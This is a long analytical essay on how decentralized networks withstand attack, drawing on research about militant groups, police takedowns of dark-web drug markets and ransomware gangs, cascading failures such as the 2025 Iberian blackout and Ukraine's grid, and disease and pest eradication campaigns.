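The groups in the coalition that assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar al-Sadat, in 1981 disagreed about strategy. To prevent leaks, the plotters told some local leaders about the plan only hours beforehand. These leaders were unprepared for the uprising that was meant to follow, and the government crushed it in days. More than 300 members of the coalition went on trial, and the network broke into rival factions. The Egyptian state replaced Sadat with Hosni Mubarak, who ruled for almost 30 years.

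Secret networks may also be poor at learning. For two years, Montreal police repeatedly seized a drug network's shipments but left the traffickers free in order to gather evidence. The traffickers blamed each other and took bigger risks to recover their losses, and the network eventually collapsed. In the 1880s, German anarchists knew that police kept arresting the couriers who smuggled their banned newspaper. One proposed giving the job to a small, trusted commission, but others objected that a single distribution center would be easier to attack. Both views were reasonable, but nobody could choose between them, and the arrests continued.

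Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones chose prominent networks, which should show this form of organization at its best, so the failures they found are more telling. But the two researchers do not count how often hierarchies failed in similar ways. For example, they praise the cohesion of Peru's Shining Path, although its dependence on Abimael Guzmán later proved disastrous. The Red Brigades adopted a stricter hierarchy to keep out infiltrators, and the Italian state still defeated them.

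OODA Loop's *Can Strategy Be Crowdsourced?*, by the security analyst Adam Elkus, draws on the political scientist David Tucker to argue that most successful insurgent and terrorist networks combine centralized and decentralized organization. A central leadership sets goals, allocates resources and enforces standards, while local units decide how to act. Elkus contrasts these networks with Anonymous, a loose hacker collective that took down some of the Church of Scientology's websites and drew crowds into the streets, but had no way to follow up its early success.

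Al-Qaeda fits this pattern. In the 1990s a council chose and funded its major operations, while regional affiliates had considerable freedom. After it lost its base in Afghanistan in 2001, local cells acted more independently and often made amateurish mistakes. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones therefore think that forcing al-Qaeda to decentralize probably made it less dangerous. They wrote in 2008, before Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch and seized territory, though Islamic State was itself hierarchical when it did so.

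The claim that most successful networks are mixed leaves out the mixed networks that failed, a flaw it shares with the story of the Apache. A mixed structure also gives the attacker a center to strike, as Hamas and Hezbollah found. The Mapuche reduced this risk by choosing war leaders only when they needed them, so in peacetime the Spaniards had no supreme commander to kill.

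## Police takedowns of criminal networks and online markets

When police close an online drug market, researchers can often measure how far trade fell and how fast it returned, because customers leave reviews and pay in Bitcoin, a digital currency that records every payment in a public ledger. Nobody knows how much the Aztec markets sold in the weeks before and after Cortés took Tenochtitlan. Police have also closed online drug markets many times, so researchers can compare repeated attempts, which a single conquest doesn't allow.

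After a police takedown, the targeted organization may recover, or the criminal activity may continue without it. Much of the disagreement about whether takedowns work comes from measuring one of these outcomes and drawing conclusions about the other.

### Dutch drug networks

In 2014 Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot published a study of illegal cannabis growing in the Netherlands. According to Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016), they combined intelligence that a Dutch police unit had gathered from January 2008 to January 2012, some of it from informants, with arrest records from the same region and period. They used this data to map a network active in several criminal markets, then dropped everyone not involved in cannabis from the map.

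They then worked out which jobs the business needed. Some workers were easy to replace because many people could do their jobs. The weak points were the coordinators, the owners of shops that sell growing equipment, and specialists such as people who tamper with a building's electricity supply.

The team simulated five ways of removing people. Two targeted the best-connected members, two targeted those with valuable skills, and one chose at random. The simulated network then repaired itself under one of three rules. None of the five strategies disrupted it effectively, and some left it more efficient than before. According to Public Safety Canada, this was likely because the original network was inefficient and had no need to improve until it lost members. Recently formed networks were easier to disrupt, as Jordan and Price found with terrorist groups.

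The removals and repairs were simulated on a network of real people. If finding a new electrician takes months in practice but the repair rules make it quick, the simulation will overstate how well the network recovers.

In a more recent Dutch study, *The Paradox of Intervention* (2025), van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees simulated criminals who could choose how to respond to arrests. They used national police intelligence from 2006 to 2023, in which each person had between one and nine roles and dealt mainly with people in different roles. In the model, each person weighs the gains from working with such partners against the risks, and can add links, drop them or give up crime. Arresting the people who connected different parts of the network reduced crime most at first, but the effect faded. After random arrests, many networks returned to their earlier state. Some interventions increased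 crime while reducing the number of links between criminals, which made the network harder for police to see.

Duijn and colleagues, by contrast, had expected that a network that keeps reorganizing to become more efficient would eventually grow more visible and give police new openings. The two studies differ over whether criminals who are rebuilding care more about efficiency or secrecy. Police records are a poor way to find out, because a network leaves fewer traces in them whether it has shrunk or gone into hiding.

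Van Elteren and colleagues cite Operation Venetic, in which British, French and Dutch authorities made more than 800 arrests in 2020, as a real example of recovery. Within months, Dutch officers were reporting huge drug seizures in Rotterdam, and British drug markets soon rebounded. However, the large seizures could also mean that police had become better at finding drugs.

Real arrests may also do less structural damage than simulated ones. In *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (2020), Requião da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues studied a Brazilian police raid on a child abuse forum on the dark web. They calculated that completely breaking up the forum's core of active users would have required removing about 60 percent of them. The actual arrests affected the network's connections about as much as random losses would have. Police have to arrest people they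 can identify and prosecute, who may not be the people whose removal would split the network.

### Where the customers went

A dark-web market is a website people reach through software that hides their location. Sellers advertise there, and the market often arranges for someone to hold the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. Each market is centralized, like a drug cartel, because it depends on one site and the few people who run it, but the wider trade is decentralized.

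*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) is the largest study of closures. It covers 31 markets and 24 closures from June 2011 to July 2019, using data on 133 million Bitcoin transactions. Total trade across the markets recovered in nine days on average, and in half the cases within three. Five days after a closure, 85 percent of the users who would normally have come back were trading on another market.

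About two thirds of the users who moved went to the same market, typically one of the largest still open. They needed no instructions, because each user only had to guess where the others would go, and a large market was the obvious guess. The students in the consensus experiments had no such obvious choice. But the movement also created a new center, because the favorite destination's share of all trade roughly doubled to 27 percent in about six days.

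The users who quit were mostly small customers. The median user who moved had traded $3,883 in all, compared with $387 for the median user who quit. Trade can therefore recover even when many users quit.

Police raids caused fewer than half of the 24 closures. Most of the others were exit scams, in which the administrators disappear with their customers' money. Unlike a raid, an exit scam doesn't make customers fear arrest, so the nine-day average may understate how long trade takes to recover from a raid.

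Operation Onymous suggests that the online drug trade can recover from police takedowns. On November 5, 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed several markets, including Silk Road 2, and arrested 17 people. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, tracked five large markets, three of which the police had closed, and used customer reviews to estimate sales. Sales fell for nine weeks, even on the two markets that police had left alone, then rebounded to well above their earlier level. Prices hardly changed.

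Most dealers from the closed markets did not visibly return. Twelve weeks later, only 8 percent of those who had sold solely on the closed markets were selling on the two surviving markets, compared with 81 percent of those who had sold solely on the surviving ones. Some of the missing dealers had probably changed their names or gone to smaller sites, and Décary-Hétu and Giommoni could not trace them. The two researchers also worked from incomplete weekly copies of the sites, so the broad trend is more reliable than any one week's figure. Still, sales recovered much better than the known sellers did.

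An exit scam a few months later may have driven away more sellers than Onymous did. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* covers 39 markets and estimates that 627 sellers disappeared after Onymous and 910 after Evolution closed in March 2015, when its administrators absconded. Evolution was the largest market at the time, which may explain the difference, but betrayal by administrators is also a different kind of shock from losing a website.

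### Lost trust

In 2017 police took advantage of customers' tendency to move to another market when one closes. Dutch police secretly took over a market called Hansa and ran it for 27 days, switching off the encryption of private messages so that they could read customers' addresses. Meanwhile, the FBI closed AlphaBay, then the biggest market, without announcing that it was responsible. Many AlphaBay users fled to Hansa. On July 20 the police shut Hansa and revealed what they had done. The joint effort is usually called Operation Bayonet, although *Crypto-market enforcement* (Afilipoaie and Shortis, 2018) uses that name for the AlphaBay action alone and calls the Hansa one GraveSac.

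In *Lost in the Dream?* (2018), van Wegberg and Verburgh examine 220 dealers who joined another site, Dream Market, in July and August 2017. They traced 131 of the dealers to AlphaBay, Hansa or both, almost always AlphaBay, and found no history for the other 89. Two thirds of the 131 had kept both their usernames and their encryption keys. After July 20, the number of new arrivals from AlphaBay leveled off, hardly any recognizable Hansa dealers arrived, and the number of dealers without a history kept growing. Van Wegberg and Verburgh infer that many dealers had abandoned their old identities because the police might know them.

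Changing names hurts a dealer's business. Buyers can't inspect the goods or sue, so they rely on a seller's record, and a dealer with a new name has none.

Buyers have an even stronger reason to leave. Suppose a buyer gains $20 from each successful order and loses $100 whenever a seller cheats, which happens 5 percent of the time. An order is then worth an average of

0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $100 = $14.

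If the site closes, the buyer can gain the same $14 elsewhere. But if there is a 1 percent chance that police are running the site, and getting caught would cost the buyer $5,000, the expected loss is $50 per order and buying no longer makes sense. Any chance above about 0.3 percent outweighs the $14 gain. The same suspicion applies to every other market, including those that police have never touched, so it acts as a common cause of failure.

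In *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, Duxbury and Haynie (2020) simulated attacks on a model of a real drug market with 7,295 users. Removing the most important members worked well on a large scale. But when an attack could reach only a small part of the market, flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more buyers and transactions than removing members did.

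The evidence from real markets is weaker. Some of the 89 dealers without a history may have been beginners, and few people would have come from Hansa in any case because it was much smaller than AlphaBay. The study also ended within weeks. ElBahrawy and colleagues, whose data include both closures, found that total trade recovered after each. Many dealers probably lost their reputations because of Operation Bayonet, but it did not stop the trade for long.

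Police have had similar results with "booters," services that knock websites offline for a fee. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reports that a global takedown had limited effects on booter activity, but that booters became less popular and people saw more risk in using them.

### LockBit and Operation Endgame

LockBit was a leading supplier of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its developers leased the software to other criminals, called affiliates, who broke into computers and shared the ransoms. According to government agencies cited by SecurityWeek, the operation hit more than 2,500 organizations in over 120 countries.

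In February 2024, police from about a dozen countries seized the LockBit gang's systems in Operation Cronos. They took 11,000 domains, according to Fortune (2024), and posted announcements about the operation on the gang's website. LockBit resurfaced a week later.

*Inside LockBit* (2025) reports that the group survived the operation and remained active throughout 2024, but cites an industry estimate that its revenue fell by almost 80 percent. In May 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency judged that LockBit was running at limited capacity. Police had gained access to its internal systems, so affiliates had reason to fear that its records would identify them, and restoring the servers could not remove that fear.

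A leaked database shows that LockBit was still dealing with affiliates and victims between December 2024 and April 2025. The leak further damaged the group's reputation for secrecy. LockBit's software may outlast the organization that wrote it. Analysts examined a new version, LockBit 5.0, in September 2025 and again in early 2026, but DeepStrike, a security company, notes that similar code can't prove that the original administrators are in charge.

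LockBit's affiliates can lease a rival's product, so an 80 percent fall in LockBit's revenue does not mean that ransomware fell by as much. Smeets, MacColl and colleagues compare LockBit with three other cases in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures* and warn against mistaking publicity for impact.

Operation Endgame targets an earlier stage of the business, the malware that first gets criminals into a victim's computer. Many gangs buy this access from the same suppliers, so one takedown can affect all of them. Endgame has also continued for more than two years, whereas Onymous was a one-time operation.

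The police action of May 2024 was the largest ever against botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. A year later, police took down about 300 servers and 650 domains and obtained arrest warrants for 20 people. According to *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, on the operation's website, this round targeted new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the first. Riehle (2025), in *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*, lists seven types of malware hit that month. Two of them, Bumblebee and Trickbot, had also been targets in 2024.

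Police took down another 1,025 servers in November 2025. In June 2026 they disabled 326 servers and 142 domains belonging to three malware services, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). Microsoft had linked two of the three to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May. The supply of malware was still large after two years of takedowns.

It might have been larger without them. Counts of seized servers measure police activity, and criminals can rent new servers, so the official totals don't show how much crime the operation prevented. The police have also used seized records against customers. After the first round, they traced buyers of one botnet's services through its database, searched homes and detained five people. As with Hansa, this could make customers wary of suppliers that police have not yet reached.

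### How small the attacks were

Onymous led to 17 arrests, while Décary-Hétu and Giommoni's data cover 7,280 dealers over about 15 months. AlphaBay had more than 40,000 sellers and 200,000 buyers, according to the American attorney general, and nearly all of them were still free after the market closed. In Levins's model of insects, the equivalent would be destroying a few busy crossing points and leaving almost every occupied field alone.

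After a closure, customers also still wanted drugs and dealers still had stock to sell, so both had an immediate reason to find each other again. Trade might have recovered quickly for this reason even if it had been much more centralized. A protest movement that loses its meeting place lacks this commercial incentive to regroup.

Police also face limits that a total attacker would not. They need evidence that will stand up in court, and they can't arrest suspects in countries that refuse to cooperate. *Assessing the Aftermath* contrasts the small budgets for policing online crime with the tens of billions of dollars a year that governments spend on disrupting larger illegal markets. The markets that ElBahrawy and colleagues studied also shared anonymity software and a currency, and both kept working throughout. The markets' rapid recovery is good evidence that the trade could survive the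 loss of a site, but it doesn't show whether the trade could survive the loss of the shared software or currency.

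## Cascading failures in power, communication and transport networks

Online drug markets recovered quickly while the software and currency they shared kept working. Almost everyone depends on power and communication networks in the same way. These two networks also depend on each other, because power companies control their equipment over data links that run on electricity. A failure in either network can therefore cause failures in the other, which may cause more in the first. A chain in which each failure causes the next is called a cascade.

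### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, described the best-known model of this process, which the journal Nature published in 2010. Two networks have the same number of nodes, and every node has one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the giant component of its own network. With a power network and a communication network, a cascade runs as follows:

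1. Some power nodes fail at random, and their communication partners fail with them.
2. These losses cut other power nodes off from the giant component, so they fail too, along with their partners.
3. The new losses cut off more communication nodes, whose power partners then fail.
4. The process repeats until a round causes no new failures.

If both networks have random links, with an average of ⟨k⟩ per node, the pair collapses when the share of nodes that survive the first step falls below

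2.4554/⟨k⟩.

With four links per node, the pair collapses when random losses reach about 39 percent, whereas a single network of this kind lasts until they reach 75 percent.

The pair of networks also collapses suddenly, whereas a single network declines gradually. By the model's equations, an initial loss of 38 percent ends with about 37 percent of the nodes still working, while an initial loss of 40 percent ends with none. After the 40 percent loss, the working share falls to 53 percent in the first round and 43 percent in the second. The losses then slow to less than two percentage points a round before speeding up again, so an observer might wrongly think during the slowdown that the worst was over. No working nodes remain after round 15.

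Hubs protect a single network against random losses but make a pair of coupled networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a node in the other that has only one or two links, and the hub fails when that node does.

Weaker coupling can make the decline gradual again. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, a review of this work, compared networks in which 80 percent of the nodes needed a partner with networks in which only 10 percent did. The first kind collapsed suddenly and the second declined smoothly. Emergency generators at communication sites weaken the coupling in this way. The review also shows a simulated cascade on a map of Italy, which had a nationwide blackout in 2003. The simulation assumes that each server depends on the nearest power station, so it is not evidence of how the real blackout spread.

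### Power flows on the Polish grid

Power grids fail differently from the networks in this model. When a power line fails, its current shifts at once to other routes and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. An area cut off from the main grid can also keep its power if local generators meet its demand.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, simulated these flows on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. They added a communication network with a similar layout and disabled 5 percent of the nodes at random. Once a simulated minute, a control center collected measurements, worked out the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve overloaded lines, and sent out orders. The researchers varied the share of power nodes with a communication link and tried three designs:

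- In the first, communication equipment had reliable batteries and kept working through a power failure.
- In the second, it could fail when its area lost power.
- In the third, it could fail in the same way, and any generators and customers linked to it then shut down immediately.

More coupling made the grid steadily more robust in the first two designs and less robust in the third. When Korkali and colleagues applied the older model to the same networks, coupling was always harmful. That model includes the ways a link can spread failure but leaves out the link's purpose, which in the first two designs included carrying the orders that stopped a cascade from spreading.

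Korkali and colleagues call the third design unrealistic because engineers work hard to avoid it. Their model is the better guide to real grids, but they tested it only against random failures, and every design relied on one control center. They also assumed that voltage stayed normal everywhere. This simplification is common, but abnormal voltage caused a real grid to collapse in 2025.

### The Iberian blackout

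At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their grid power. The blackout affected about 55 million people, according to Bialek's *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026). It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single cause.

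Part of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment can lower the voltage nearby by absorbing reactive power or raise it by supplying more. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators need equipment to control it in every region.

Half an hour before the collapse, power flows started to swing back and forth. Operators stopped the swings by reconnecting spare lines and reducing exports, among other measures. This left many lines lightly loaded, and lightly loaded lines raise voltage.

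Just after 12:32, the output of large solar and wind plants in Spain fell by about 500 megawatts. Most of Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Albustami and Taha (2026) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a typical setting, each megawatt of lost output removed about 0.2 megavars of absorption. The fall in output therefore removed about 100 megavars of absorption when the grid needed it.

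At 12:32:57 a transformer shut off automatically because of high voltage, disconnecting plants that produced 355 megawatts. Those plants had also been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again. Plants producing another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 more megawatts followed about a second later. Each disconnection raised the voltage at other plants. By 12:33:24 the whole system had collapsed.

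Spain had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but about 42 percent of that equipment's capacity was switched off, and staff had to connect it by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Several conventional power stations had also absorbed less than the operator asked for, and Spanish rules set no penalty for this. Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated.

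As generation fell, automatic defenses designed for a different emergency disconnected customers to balance supply and demand. This reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage further. Bialek reports that blocking these disconnections would not have prevented the grid's collapse.

In this blackout, many separately owned plants disconnected according to their own protective settings, without any headquarters failing. Each disconnection protected the owner's equipment but made the problem worse for the whole grid. Portugal's renewable plants did help control voltage, and none of the country's generators disconnected until the last few seconds, but Portugal lost power along with Spain. Automatic switches cut the lines to France in time to spare the rest of Europe.

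The blackout doesn't show which of the two models is right. The grid collapsed too quickly for a loss of communications to contribute as it does in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, and too quickly for a control center that acted once a minute, as in the Polish simulation, to respond in time. Fast automatic equipment at the plants would have helped more.

### Phones, Internet traffic and trains

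Phone masts have batteries, so mobile service failed more slowly than the grid. INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* reports that batteries at Portuguese masts last between two and eight hours. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal data from phones to show that just over 10 percent of Portuguese users had no service two hours after the collapse, rising to more than a third by the evening.

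At the worst point, about 16 percent of one operator's customers had no service, compared with more than 90 percent of another's. Kehoe attributes the gap largely to how much backup power each operator had installed. All the operators lost power from the same grid, but those with more backup power had slower and smaller failures, much as Havlin and colleagues would predict.

In the five hours after the collapse, Internet traffic fell to about 90 percent below the previous week's level in Portugal and 80 percent below it in Spain, according to a same-day analysis by the Internet services company Cloudflare (2025). *When the Lights Went Out*, by Hohlfeld, describes a study of four large Internet exchanges, where separate networks pass traffic to each other. Traffic at these exchanges, which are part of the network's core, fell less, by 33 to 70 percent, to about its usual level at night. The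 exchanges kept running, but many of their users had no power for a router or a computer.

Some hours later, backup generators failed at one large data center that had kept running when the national grid went down. Hohlfeld and his colleagues found that this disrupted global Internet routing more than the blackout had. So many networks connected at the data center that a partial power failure in that one building affected all of them.

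Trains had no comparable reserve. Michigan Public's *Spain and Portugal begin recovering from a massive blackout* (2025) reported that the blackout stranded 116 trains in Spain, and Euronews' *Thousands stranded as power outage hits Iberian Peninsula* (2025) reported that about 35,000 rail and underground passengers were rescued there. A year later, a Portuguese parliamentary working group recommended at least 72 hours of backup power for critical infrastructure, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2026).

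### Restarting a grid

A dead grid is hard to restart because most power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls. Operators can get this power from a neighboring grid or from a black-start plant, which can start by itself. Many black-start plants are hydroelectric and need little more than water and a battery to start.

Operators then connect a few customers and another power station, and repeat this until they have a small working island. Supply and demand have to match at every step, or the island's frequency drifts and its generators shut down again. Newly connected lines carry little power, so high voltage is a danger here too. Before joining two islands, operators must match their voltage, frequency and timing.

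A preliminary chronology from ENTSO-E (2025) shows that Spain received power from France 11 minutes after the collapse and from Morocco 20 minutes after that. Spanish hydroelectric plants began their own black starts within the hour. Their reservoirs were full at that time of year, according to the BBC's *How Spain powered back to life from unprecedented national blackout*.

Portugal borders only Spain, which had also lost power. Portugal's two black-start plants failed to start at first. One succeeded after about three and a half hours and the other after about five. An hour later, a line from Spain began to supply Portugal, which sped up the restoration. Operators restored Portugal's transmission grid, the high-voltage lines that carry power around the country, about 12 hours after the collapse. Spain's took almost 16 hours, but Spain had lost more than four times as much demand. Some customers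 waited longer, and Spain did not restore 99.95 percent of demand until 7:00 the next morning, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator.

Communication problems between grid companies and large customers also hampered the restart, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. The dependence of power on communications therefore mattered during the recovery, though it had little effect during the collapse. Danziger and Barabási described this pattern, in which damage to one network slows the repair of another.

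### Many owners, one grid

Europe's Internet exchanges belong to many organizations in dozens of countries, and traffic can move from one to another, so they look like a decentralized target. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, examined how far the exchanges depend on the same electrical substations, which connect high-voltage lines and supply the areas around them. The researchers mapped 275 exchanges in 552 buildings. Many exchanges operate in several buildings, and many of the buildings are shared by several exchanges.

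The exchanges' dependence was concentrated in widely shared substations. In simulations that removed the most widely shared substations first, half of the exchanges' sites lost power after 16 percent of the relevant substations had failed. When the researchers shuffled the map at random, more than twice as many substations had to fail to produce the same result. Two exchanges with different owners and separate equipment may therefore lose power at the same time.

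In simulation, most of the damage from a large failure spread through the grid. Removing the 5 percent of substations most central to the grid, which directly supplied only 0.1 percent of the exchange sites, split the grid into islands and left between 9 and 52 percent of the sites without power. The range is wide because the outcome depends on whether each island can balance supply and demand. When Europe's grid split in 2006, all three islands kept running, but Italy in 2003 and Iberia in 2025 blacked out after separating from their neighbors.

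Spare routes may depend on the same power grid as the routes they replace. In live tests, Shreedhar and colleagues withdrew one site at a time from a research network and tracked where that site's traffic went. Typically, about two thirds of the affected addresses moved to the four nearest sites. In continental Europe, those sites are often on the same interconnected grid as the withdrawn one.

The study also found that modest protection can help a great deal. In one test, a simulated attacker could disable any ten substations. Backup power at ten carefully chosen substations reduced the number of exchange sites knocked offline by 72 percent, compared with 52 percent when the ten were chosen by the best simple ranking. But a set chosen for one kind of threat sometimes gave no protection against another. A compromise set gave 62 to 81 percent as much protection as a specialized set.

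These figures are estimates. Companies rarely publish which substation supplies a building, so Shreedhar and colleagues assumed it was one of the nearest three. This was right for 58 of the 61 buildings they could check. They also assumed that a substation with backup would survive an attack, which is optimistic if the attacker destroys equipment.

The effect of a power outage depends as much on its duration as on its location. The industry standard requires data centers to store 12 hours of fuel, so only a longer outage should force a compliant site to close. The Iberian blackout lasted more than 12 hours in Spain, yet eight companies kept their data centers in the region running. They may have had more fuel than the standard requires, or regained local power before the whole grid was restored.

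### Heathrow's three connections

London's Heathrow Airport closed for most of a day after losing one of its three separate electricity supplies. Late on March 20, 2025, a transformer caught fire at a substation outside the airport, and the other transformers there soon shut down. Britain's National Energy System Operator, the public body that reviewed the incident, concluded in July 2025 that moisture in an insulating part most likely caused the fire. Tests had found signs of the moisture in 2018, but the substation's owner had not replaced the part.

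Heathrow's two other power supplies kept working, but the airport's internal network had been built so that losing any one supply would cut power to some essential systems. Staff took about 10 to 12 hours to move those systems to another supply. The closure disrupted more than 270,000 passenger journeys.

The airport had spare capacity but could not use it quickly. A diagram of its three independent connections would have made the system look robust because it would have left out the time needed to switch between them. The review also found that electricity companies generally did not know which of their customers ran critical services, so they could not easily account for those customers in their plans.

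### Ukraine's grid under attack

The failures in Iberia and at Heathrow were accidents, and repairs began as soon as they were over. Ukraine's engineers have had to repair their grid under repeated mass strikes, which Russia began in October 2022. On November 23, 2022, a wave of strikes disconnected all of Ukraine's working nuclear plants and left most of the country without power. Engineers had reconnected the regions by the next day, but the grid could then meet only about half of demand.

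By 2024 Ukraine had lost more than two thirds of its prewar generating capacity to occupation, destruction or damage, according to the International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter* (2024). The grid kept working as a single national system, with long planned outages that rotated among districts.

One reason is that repair crews have restored some equipment many times, often with more strikes expected. More than 160 energy workers had died by early 2026. Crews also need parts. A large transformer can weigh more than 200 tons and take over a year to build, so Ukraine has relied on stockpiles, protective shelters and equipment from abroad. In 2025 Lithuania finished sending the parts of an entire disused power plant, about 2,400 tons in 149 shipments.

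Ukraine also imports electricity through the continental European grid, which it joined in March 2022, three weeks after the invasion began. The combined limit on imports by Ukraine and Moldova rose from 1.7 gigawatts in 2024 to about 2.3 gigawatts by January 2026.

Small generators and batteries have helped as well. Hospitals, waterworks and heating companies installed gas-fired units, and in September 2025 a private company opened 200 megawatts of battery storage across six sites. Spreading equipment out makes each strike less damaging, but the gas-fired units still share a fuel supply. In October 2025 Russian strikes knocked out a large part of Ukraine's gas production.

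Ukraine has not recovered much of the generating capacity it lost. Europe's largest nuclear plant, with a capacity of nearly 6 gigawatts, has been under Russian occupation since March 2022 and has supplied no power to Ukraine since that September. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky declared an energy emergency and said that the country could generate about 11 gigawatts but needed 18. Even with maximum imports, Ukraine was almost 5 gigawatts short. That month, one attack cut off heating to nearly 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv.

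The grid also has less margin for accidents than before. On January 31, 2026, two major lines failed at almost the same time. Officials blamed a technical fault. The resulting cascade cut electricity across parts of Ukraine and Moldova and stopped Kyiv's metro. Crews restored most of the power within hours.

Russia has therefore inflicted great hardship and repeated temporary failures, but it has not paralyzed Ukraine. This is good evidence that a damaged grid can survive years of attack, but weaker evidence that it could do so alone, because Ukraine drew power, transformers and money from countries whose grids and factories were intact. Spain likewise restarted with power from France and Morocco, while Portugal waited for Spain to recover. If an attacker had disabled the neighboring grids and the transformer factories at the same time, Ukraine's crews would have had little to work with beyond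 their own stocks.

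## Eradication campaigns against pathogens and invasive species

Ukraine's engineers could keep repairing their grid partly because undamaged countries sent power and parts. Eradication campaigns against a virus or a pest have to prevent a similar recovery, because a few survivors or newcomers can restart the population. These campaigns are total attacks on targets that have no center, since no single virus or rat directs the others.

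Governments have eradicated two diseases, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest, and conservationists have cleared rats, goats and other animals from hundreds of islands. A population can therefore be destroyed even if it has no center and breeds quickly. But many campaigns have failed, including some that came within a few cases of success.

### Control, elimination and eradication

*The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) gives definitions from a 1997 international workshop. Control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level, and elimination means reducing new cases or infections to zero in one region. Both require continued work. Eradication means reducing infections to zero worldwide, permanently, so that the work can stop. Extinction means that the organism no longer exists even in laboratories, which nobody has achieved with smallpox.

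Elimination in this sense is local, so it is a weaker aim than eliminating an opponent. It is also much more common than eradication. WHO's *Progress against neglected tropical diseases requires sustained action* (2026) reports that 63 countries had eliminated at least one such disease by June 2026, up from 42 at the end of 2020. Nobody has yet eradicated any of these diseases, so each of the 63 countries must keep watching for the return of those it has eliminated.

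Pest eradication covers a smaller area, but the standard is just as strict. In the mid-1990s, the Australian government scientists Bomford and O'Brien defined eradication in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* as removing every wild member of a species from a chosen area, permanently and by a fixed date. They argued that a campaign without a date is really continuing control. They also noted that 15 of California's 27 "successful" insect eradications were of the same fruit fly.

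### Five conditions

Most of what Dowdle and Bomford and O'Brien require comes down to five conditions:

1. The attacker removes members faster than the population replaces them, at every density.
2. No new members arrive from outside.
3. Every individual that could breed is at risk.
4. The attacker can detect the target when very few are left.
5. Money and public support last until the end.

Bomford and O'Brien treat the first three conditions as essential and the others as reasons to prefer eradication to control. Dowdle gives three main indicators that a disease can be eradicated: an effective way to stop transmission, a practical test for infections that could spread, and an organism that needs humans to complete its life cycle. If the organism can also live in animals, it may survive there even after every person is vaccinated.

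The first condition is hard to meet because a cull leaves more food for the survivors, which then breed faster and live longer. For culled populations, Bomford and O'Brien cite annual growth rates of 20 percent for wild horses, 75 percent for goats and 86 percent for pigs. If hunters cull once a year after breeding, they must kill 46 percent of the pigs (0.86/1.86) or 17 percent of the horses just to stop the population growing.

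In an outbreak, new infections replace those that end. If each patient would infect five others in an unprotected population, a vaccine that always works must reach more than 80 percent of people to bring the average below one new infection per patient. The outbreak then shrinks. Desertion in an army also declines when each deserter persuades, on average, fewer than one other soldier to leave.

Support for eradication is hard to sustain because most of the benefits come long after the costs. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a saving of $1 million in 30 years is worth only about $57,000 today. A government that has to choose between clinics now and a disease-free country in a generation may reasonably prefer the clinics.

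Few targets meet all five conditions. Dowdle reports that an international task force considered more than 80 infectious diseases in 1993 and judged six eradicable. Bomford and O'Brien found no case in which anyone had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from a whole continent.

### Smallpox and rinderpest

Smallpox was infecting at least 10 million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

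Smallpox was an unusually good target. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash, and most transmission happened after the rash appeared. Survivors were immune for life, and no animal carried the virus. The vaccine was cheap, tolerated heat and could protect people even a few days after exposure.

The smallpox campaign at first aimed to vaccinate at least 80 percent of people in the affected countries, but later relied on finding patients. Health workers showed villagers a picture of a child with the rash, asked whether they had seen anything like it, and offered rewards for reports. When they found a case, they isolated the patient and vaccinated the people nearby. This could end an outbreak even where many people were unvaccinated, because smallpox usually spread slowly and through close contact. Each patient led the teams to the people most at risk, so they didn't need a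 map of the whole network. India reported more than 180,000 cases in 1974 and had its last in May 1975.

Rinderpest, a relative of measles, killed cattle and buffalo in huge numbers. From the early 1960s, African governments vaccinated cattle in 22 countries and nearly eliminated the disease. They then let vaccination lapse while small pockets of infection remained, and in the early 1980s rinderpest again spread across much of the continent.

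The second attempt to eradicate rinderpest used a better vaccine, which could last for weeks without refrigeration. In parts of Ethiopia and southern Sudan that government teams could not safely reach, herders learned to vaccinate one another's cattle. Wild buffalo and antelope could also catch the virus, but it did not last long in them without cattle as a source of reinfection.

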